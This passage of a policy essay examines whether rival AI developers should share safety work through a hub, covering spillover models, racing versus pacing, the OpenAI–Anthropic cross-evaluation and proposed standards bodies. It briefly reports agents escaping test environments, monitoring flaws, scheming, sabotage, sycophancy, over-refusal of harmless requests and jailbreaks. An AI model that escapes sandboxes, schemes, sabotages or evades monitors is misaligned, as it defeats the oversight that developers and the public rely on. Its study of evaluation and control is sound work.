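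A research hub could also change the spillover itself. In an erratum published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that firms sharing an integrated laboratory could raise it to 1, with each making full use of the other's results. Under the formulas above, two firms that decide separately at a spillover of 0.2 do 0.263 of research each. If they share every result but still choose their own contributions, research falls to 1 ÷ 7 = 0.143 each, because each leaves more of the work to the other. Each firm's cost saving, including what it gains from its rival's research, drops slightly from 0.316 to 0.286. If they share everything and also set contributions jointly, research rises to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 each and the saving to 0.8. So on these numbers, a hub that opened its results to all members without fixing what each must contribute would do slightly worse than no hub.

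The model is a rough guide to AI safety because it has two identical firms whose research lowers costs, whereas much safety research prevents harm. If an accident at one developer harms the others, each developer gains from its rivals' safety work even when it learns nothing from that work. Adding this shared harm to the model would move the dividing line below one half, so coordination would increase safety research in more cases than the original result suggests.

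### Which safety work spills over

Early-stage, generic research spills over more than work on a particular product, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin observed in the erratum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms, and that exploratory safety research also has large upfront costs, so companies probably do too little of it. Nobody has estimated *b* for particular kinds of AI safety work, so the table is a rough judgement based on what each kind produces.

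| Work | Benefit to rivals | Benefit to the developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of testing for dangerous abilities | High: they can run the same tests | Low |
| Lessons from incidents | High where systems are similar | Low |
| Methods of interpreting a model's internal computations | High once published | Moderate |
| Training models to follow instructions | Moderate to high once rivals copy it | High |
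| Repairing one company's monitoring software | Low | Low to moderate |

Test methods and incident lessons suit a hub best. A rival that learns how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment can check its own environment for the same weakness, and OpenAI loses no customers as a result. By contrast, repairing the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring does little for other developers, though the method of looking for such flaws might help them.

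Developers have more reason to guard safety work that also improves the product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI follow human wishes, and it then became a standard part of making chatbots useful. Developers will pay for research like this without a hub, but they may not want a rival to see it early.

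Competition can even increase safety spending when customers notice the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build competing products on it. The competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, so they would spend less if they set their safety budgets jointly to raise that profit, much as in the low-spillover case above. The supplier may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits it creates further down the chain. Frontier developers often supply models to other companies but also sell chatbots directly to the public, so both results may apply to the same company.

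Some safety research is valuable to rivals but dangerous to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) contrasts research on models' internal computations, which companies can publish without much trouble, with some research on resisting attacks, which could teach attackers how to get past the defences. A hub could share such findings with its members in confidence, which would let rivals benefit from them without helping attackers, as long as the findings stayed confidential.

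Sharing can also hurt one company a lot while helping each of the others a little. A developer that reports an embarrassing failure bears the bad publicity alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes a similar problem in preparing for AI emergencies, where many parties benefit but the burden falls on whoever must slow down, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Developers also have motives other than profit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that the leading companies' founders cited large-scale AI risk as one of their reasons for starting them, and the companies' employees may do more safety research than commercial incentives alone would produce.

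### Racing and pacing

Developers that share safety research must still decide how fast to build more capable models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model this choice for two firms, each of which sets a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks the highest capability the world can currently handle without risk of disaster. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

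Fudenberg and Koh ask which of two patterns of behaviour, racing or pacing, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, when the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If one firm is ahead, the other develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

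The answer depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability and β the smaller rate at which they shrink with its rival's. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Racing gives both firms extra growth, and this outweighs the danger.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground to a rival that keeps racing.
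- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle region resembles the payoff example after the reward for exploitation fell to 3. Each firm would choose restraint if it expected the other to, so convincing each that the other will show restraint might be enough.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is 0.3 whenever capability exceeds the safety threshold by any amount. The firms then move through all three regions as safety progress gets faster.

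| Speed of safety progress | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

If the hazard is constant, fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium. The result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress still widens the range of risks at which firms can pace, but racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard grows slowly enough, even when safety progresses almost as fast as development can. Safety progress that fast also makes racing less dangerous, because the racers never get far above the threshold. It is unknown which case is closer to real AI development.

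Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so no firm in their model can change it. That a hub could raise this speed is an inference from the model, not one of its results. If a hub did raise it, developers might find it easier to pace themselves, but somebody would still have to fund the work. Both firms face the same threshold, so a firm that paid to raise it would help its rival as much as itself. This is a spillover of 1, the level at which firms deciding separately do the least research.

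A hub could affect the race more directly by revealing what developers have built. In an extension of the model, a new capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay. A firm can therefore speed up secretly and secure a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The economists suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. At low hazards, however, firms race no matter how soon each learns what the other has done.

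*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, treats stopping as permanent. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops. If neither can see clearly what the other is doing, they fall into a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. Prompt and credible information about rivals matters here too, which adds to the case for continuous assessment.

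More safety research may reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize, all of whom lose their stakes if any one of them causes a catastrophe. Each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. Requiring every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would lower that probability to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research would lower it to 4.1%, and the same progress would take 69 months.

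Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the numbers are not forecasts. The comparison also applies more to computing power than to expertise, because Gan assumes diminishing returns to the chips that developers devote to safety. A hub that made each researcher more productive might achieve more. But the reason for the difference doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Extra safety work leaves each developer with as much to gain from speed as before. Gan makes the same point about the White House accord, which sets no speed limit.

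Sharing could slow the race if it covered capabilities as well as safety. In Gan's model, developers that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real developers publish late and keep much private. A safety hub would normally try to stop members from sharing capability findings, because no developer would join if its rivals could learn its methods that way.

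### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about where it is, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this disagreement alone could stop them from cooperating. The original study, by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for a catastrophe, but that uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made no difference.

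In their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how the degree of uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and another ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the trigger point, every member lost €15. Some groups knew the trigger point was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed.

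Cooperation should fail when the range is too wide. An extra €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is *W* chips wide, the chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 ÷ *W*, which is worth 15 ÷ *W* euros to the buyer. A player who expects the others to do their part gains by contributing only if 15 ÷ *W* is at least 0.95, so *W* can be no more than 15.8. Only the first two of the table's five rows are within this limit.

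| Trigger point | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Among the 30 groups in the last three rows, past the dividing line, only one reduced its risk at all, by 7%. Promises also became less reliable. Before contributing, players told their group how much they intended to give, and with the widest range, fewer than one in five gave that much. This gives AI developers a reason to doubt voluntary safety pledges while nobody can say which capability would be too dangerous.

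Students who play a game once for a few euros are only loosely comparable to frontier developers. The handful of frontier developers deal with one another for years, and Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings make cooperation easier because each side can respond later to a breach. People also cooperate more when a trigger point is uncertain than when there is no trigger point, according to the review of experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

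Mengesha applies these experiments to AI and attributes the collapse to uncertainty about either the location or the consequences of the threshold, but in the experiments only uncertainty about the location had that effect. So for a hub, arguments over exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be may matter less than whether testers can identify which capabilities bring it close.

Players can tolerate more uncertainty when they expect to lose more. In the calculation above, doubling the loss to €30 would double the tolerable range to about 32 chips. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer's research budget, which should raise developers' tolerance for uncertainty. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so it may treat a disaster that would ruin a whole country as no worse than its own bankruptcy.

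If the experiments apply to AI at all, a testing hub could encourage restraint by narrowing disagreement about dangerous capabilities. But a modest improvement might change nothing. In the experiment, every group failed even when the range was 140 to 160, a fifth as wide as the range of 100 to 200.

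## What competing AI developers have shared so far

Rivals should find it easiest to share safety work that helps others without weakening their own products, and most of what AI developers have exchanged since 2023 is work of this kind. They have written papers together, paid into a common research fund, agreed to warn each other about attacks and, once, tested each other's models. In 2026 several of their leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in development, which would be much harder.

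### Joint papers

The most prominent joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), calls models' written chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Because current models reason in ordinary language, a person or another AI can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers could lose this ability if they changed the rewards they use in training or built models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

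Twenty-two of the 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, one at Meta and one at Amazon. The two lead authors, Korbak of UK AISI and Balesni of Apollo Research, worked for organisations that no developer owns.

Companies could easily agree to such a paper because it revealed no trade secrets and bound nobody. A developer that found a better way for models to reason without words could still adopt it. The paper did prompt further research. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two inexpensive scores: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can produce both scores from a published prompt, so a developer can use the method without needing anything from a rival.

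### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a week after President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). Much of the Forum's work consists of meetings between its members' experts and outside specialists. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), meetings with biosafety experts informed three briefs. One classifies tests of a model's biological knowledge. Another sets out three tiers for reporting the results, because full publication could help someone who wants to build a weapon.

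The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropies announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for independent researchers. That is not much by current standards, since $10 million would employ about 20 people for a year at METR's top advertised salary of $503,000. The fund pools money but not specialists, because it makes grants to researchers where they already work.

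In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share voluntarily. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.

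Few details are public about what the members have exchanged since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from about a year later, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks among the subjects, but outsiders can't tell how often members warn each other. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still wanted clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, so the agreement had probably not removed companies' worries about the consequences they might face for sharing.

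Some of the warnings developers share also protect their sales. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes a joint effort against adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The copy may achieve 80 to 90% of the original's performance. Developers would have reason to cooperate against this even if they cared nothing about safety, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would report their own failures to one another.

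### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each published its own report on 27 August, after showing the other its results to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic thanked three people at OpenAI and one outsider, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for facilitating the exercise.

Both companies wanted to find out what harmful things the models might try to do in difficult simulated situations, not how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Each accessed the other's models through the public API and relaxed some external safety filters that would have interrupted the tests.

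*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Starting from 250 written scenarios, a Claude model played users and made up situations for the model under test to respond to. Another Claude model scored the conversations. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and, for comparison, two of its own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four of its own.

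| Tester | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping users do serious harm | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
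| OpenAI | Obeying built-in rules when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Inventing facts | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more |
| OpenAI | Scheming (pursuing hidden aims by deception) | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

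Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, and that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. It probably would not have published this if it wanted to embarrass its rival. The comparison is rough, though, because each company built its tests around its own models. OpenAI's prompts for testing conflicts between rules and users came from attacks on its own models, so Claude's good scores are unsurprising. Anthropic likewise designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults. Such tests may miss weaknesses that only the other company's models have.

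Unfamiliar software distorted the results in other ways. Anthropic's main test software suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. These problems are a small example of the slowdown that could cancel the benefits of pooling, although neither company measured how much time they took up.

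The two companies also had unequal access to each other's models. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. That same summer, employees of both companies signed the joint paper on why such reasoning is worth monitoring.

The exercise gave both companies ideas for better tests. OpenAI said Anthropic's results mostly confirmed its existing priorities, and found the more unusual scenarios valuable, such as those in which a model might report its own operator to the press. All the tested models were already public, so no release depended on the results. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

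The companies disagreed about how hard the work was. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought shared software and standards would make the next round easier. It considered government institutes and other independent evaluators especially useful in this area. Anthropic thought close coordination took substantial effort and often needed expertise in models its staff did not know well. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's testing, and preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use. A hub with permanent staff might ease Anthropic's difficulty, because the hub's specialists could learn each developer's systems once and keep using that knowledge.

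By the time the reports appeared, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. The testing was already over, but a tester that depends on a competitor's goodwill can lose access over an unrelated commercial dispute.

### The second round

A second round between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have ended before any testing began. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks about a legally binding agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the talks took place earlier that year and excluded unreleased models. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

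Accounts differ on whether the talks ended. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported on 22 September that they were still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on The AI Daily Brief's summary of the coverage. No sign of any testing had appeared by early December, which fits Ehsan's account better.

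Ehsan offers several plausible guesses about why the deal collapsed. A rival's testers would learn where a model fails, and could use its answers to train their own models. If a developer released a model despite a rival's written warning, the warning could later be used against the developer in court. A hub would face the same worry about liability. Even if the deal had gone through, it would have covered only models already on sale, as in 2025.

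At a conference in Los Angeles in September, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. He admitted that the rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

### Calls to pace development

By the time the petition "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, the debate had moved from sharing safety work to slowing development. The signatories said that no developer could risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,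 OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were for a slowdown that might become necessary, so people could sign without wanting one immediately. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was moving toward a similar position after the attack on Hugging Face, which had led OpenAI to pause its own training. He said on a podcast that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios.

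In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the rate at which their models improve. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as companies used it to help build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

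The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. First, each developer would give embedded assessors lasting access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei wanted companies to start on standards without waiting for legislation, and thought this would work better if assessors could verify that everyone was following them. In terms of the economic models, the assessors would give each company reason to believe that its rivals were also being careful.

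Altman agreed within hours and promised assessors similar access, but added that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. By 15 September OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would provide an institution for such work.

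Endorsing an essay is easy, and product launches continued. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first days of October alone. These releases don't prove that the promises were empty, because Amodei had asked for slower improvement at the frontier, not fewer products, and one release was a cheap small model and another a new interface. But without an agreed measure of pace, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have slowed down.

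Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the industry at all. Karpf grants that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new rules for everyone. By December Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. His follow-up essay, reviewed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes principles for a law, including outside audits, embedded assessors and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

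### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered Amodei three days after the September essay. He argued that each developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and needs no agreement with its rivals to do so. In his view, customers will not use an agent that ignores their instructions, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind, and one whose model causes harm will face significant liability.

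*Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait. The delay is direct evidence against the petition's view that no developer can risk slowing down alone. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI, and that other companies could do the same.

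Tsoy's economic model gives this argument some support, since it implies that a joint decision on safety budgets could lower spending. Coordination could also give companies cover to restrain competition. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, urged people to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions.

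Zuckerberg's argument works best for harm that customers notice and courts can trace. If an insecure agent leaks its user's messages, that is harm of this kind, and Meta had good commercial reasons to fix such problems before the launch. The incentives are weaker when the victims aren't customers, or when a model does damage inside the company before it goes on sale. Liability can also be large but tends to come late. A few weeks earlier, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Both products had been on the market for well over a decade by then.

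The disagreement matters less for a testing hub than for a joint slowdown. Zuckerberg called using independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger, more diverse group of them. So Meta might use a hub's testers without accepting a common pace of development, although it would presumably object if the hub became the only evaluator.

### Staff and control over releases

Developers have shared methods, findings and brief access with each other more readily than they have shared staff or control over releases. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish much of their work on alignment tests late or not at all.

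No developer is known to have lent safety specialists to a rival for any length of time. The 2025 exercise took staff time, but each company's people stayed at their own company and worked through an ordinary programming interface. Developers are wary even of visitors from nonprofits. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they fear embedded staff could take secrets to competitors. When METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company had both accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. A competitor's employee would probably face restrictions at least as strict.

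Safety specialists move between organisations by changing jobs. Korbak and Balesni, who led the joint paper on monitoring reasoning, both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third employee in October 2026. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Either way, OpenAI staff now have reason to be careful about talking to outsiders, which would make up most of a hub's daily work.

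Developers have had less influence over their rivals' releases, and there is no known case of one holding back a model because a competitor objected. Meta made its own decision to delay Muse. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, over the same concerns about cyberattacks that had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier that month.

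Developers have given outside organisations much more access than they have given each other. METR's pilot covered four companies' most capable internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's new assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had to test OpenAI's models without seeing the models' reasoning.

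## Which institutions have been proposed as hubs

Developers have opened their systems more readily to outsiders than to one another, and most proposals for a hub place it outside any single company. The exception is a promise OpenAI made in 2018. Of the institutions below, only METR and the British and American government institutes already test several rivals' models. The others remain proposals, so the evidence for them consists mostly of their backers' expectations.

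### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, while it was still a nonprofit. In the charter's Assist Clause, OpenAI promises that its staff will start helping another project under certain conditions. The project need only care about safety and share OpenAI's values. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when the promise might apply. The project receiving help would presumably direct the work of OpenAI's staff.

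OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away. If he is right, one of OpenAI's competitors may soon pass the threshold the charter gives as an example. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival had passed it and was careful enough to deserve help.

OpenAI has also restructured since 2018. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in exchange for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, says the most important concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If dropping out of a race counts as a safety decision, this requirement might protect directors who helped a rival at their investors'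 expense, but it would not force them to help.

A company with investors to repay is unlikely to announce that a competitor has won. OpenAI's clause still gives employees and the public a written promise to cite, and OpenAI could make it more credible by negotiating the terms of help before any developer is close to success. Even then, the clause would help only one developer, once. A frontier developer could lend safety staff to several rivals while still competing with them, but none is known to have offered this.

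### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

The industry's plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of the US standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026. Under his proposal, the body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model passed them would be covered as a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based and whether or not it published the model's weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

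Each frontier lab would submit new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to repair serious weaknesses found after release. In return, they would gain a credential that Hassabis called a "prestige kind of asset" in an Axios interview quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

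Industry would pay for the specialists and for enough computing power to test models on a large scale. The staff would first design tests with the developers, then later write their own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. They would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security. TechCentral adds that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside members from industry and government.

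Thirty days is a short time for such a body to do its work. In the earlier queue example, whose figures were invented, a job waited about 33 days on average even with three developers pooling their testers, and the test itself took another month. A hub with a 30-day window would need much more spare capacity than today's testers have, or would have to start well before the developer submitted the finished model. Dario Amodei's November essay suggests a longer interval at a different point. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The average job in the example would take about 63 days, including the wait.

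Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. This power goes far beyond testing, and a developer that accepted the tests might still refuse to let the body decide how fast it works.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found broad agreement among Amodei, Altman and Hassabis that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, and that a body should set standards, certify compliance and be able to limit access to the most dangerous systems. They disagreed mainly about who should hold that authority.

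For a time, the US government looked likely to take on part of this role. Fortune (2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The SEC was a natural choice because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it.

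The plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's September report.

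The industry body lost its planned government supervisor before it was founded. This matters for a hub because the final stage of Hassabis's design requires models to pass the tests before entering the US market. That requirement needs the force of law, since three companies acting alone can bind only themselves. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out.

#### What the authority would do

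According to 李, by late September the working group had planned for the authority to do more than set standards and certify auditors. It would also support third-party testing before a model's release and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted more testing beyond what it does, but the group had not settled how CAISI and the authority would divide the work. If the authority leaves testing to others, it will increase demand for specialists without pooling any, because accredited auditors would all recruit from the same small group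 of people.

The group was discussing candidates from both political parties and from the field for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all of them.

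Barnes and Christiano have the technical knowledge a testing hub would need, but both have other roles that could conflict with working for one. Barnes would be advising on the accreditation of auditors while running an organisation that might seek accreditation. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to a developer the authority would cover, and advises CAISI, whose work the authority might duplicate. Any hub will face such conflicts because there are so few experts to choose from.

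The authority does not appear to have launched yet, despite claims that it has. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed only that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information still described the body as a plan. None of the three companies is known to have announced a launch since.

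#### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Critics inside the industry similarly worry that open-source developers might have to meet standards they had no part in setting.

The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this concern. A start-up well behind the frontier would not have to pay or submit anything. But a company approaching the frontier would have to pass tests written under rules that its strongest competitors had agreed to and knew first. Independent directors and open-source representatives could reduce this advantage if they controlled the thresholds. Hassabis's proposal includes both groups, but it is unclear whether the authority will include them.

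Another difficulty is that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round of assessments, although their models could qualify later. The Frontier Model Forum already has a wider membership, with xAI the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation, without necessarily solving the problem. The new authority would best answer that criticism by employing testers, since the Forum has no comparable testing staff.

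### Nonprofit consortia and an endowed institute

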